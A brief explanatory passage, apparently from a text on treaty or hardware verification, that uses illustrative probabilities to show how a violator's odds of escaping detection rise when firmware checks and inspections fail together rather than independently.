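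A violator's chance of escaping detection depends on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that firmware would expose a violation 50 percent of the time, inspections 40 percent and intelligence 30 percent. If the three are independent, the violator escapes all of them 21 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). But if the violator uses a firmware flaw that also hides the violation from inspectors, only intelligence can expose it, and the chance of escape rises to 70 percent.
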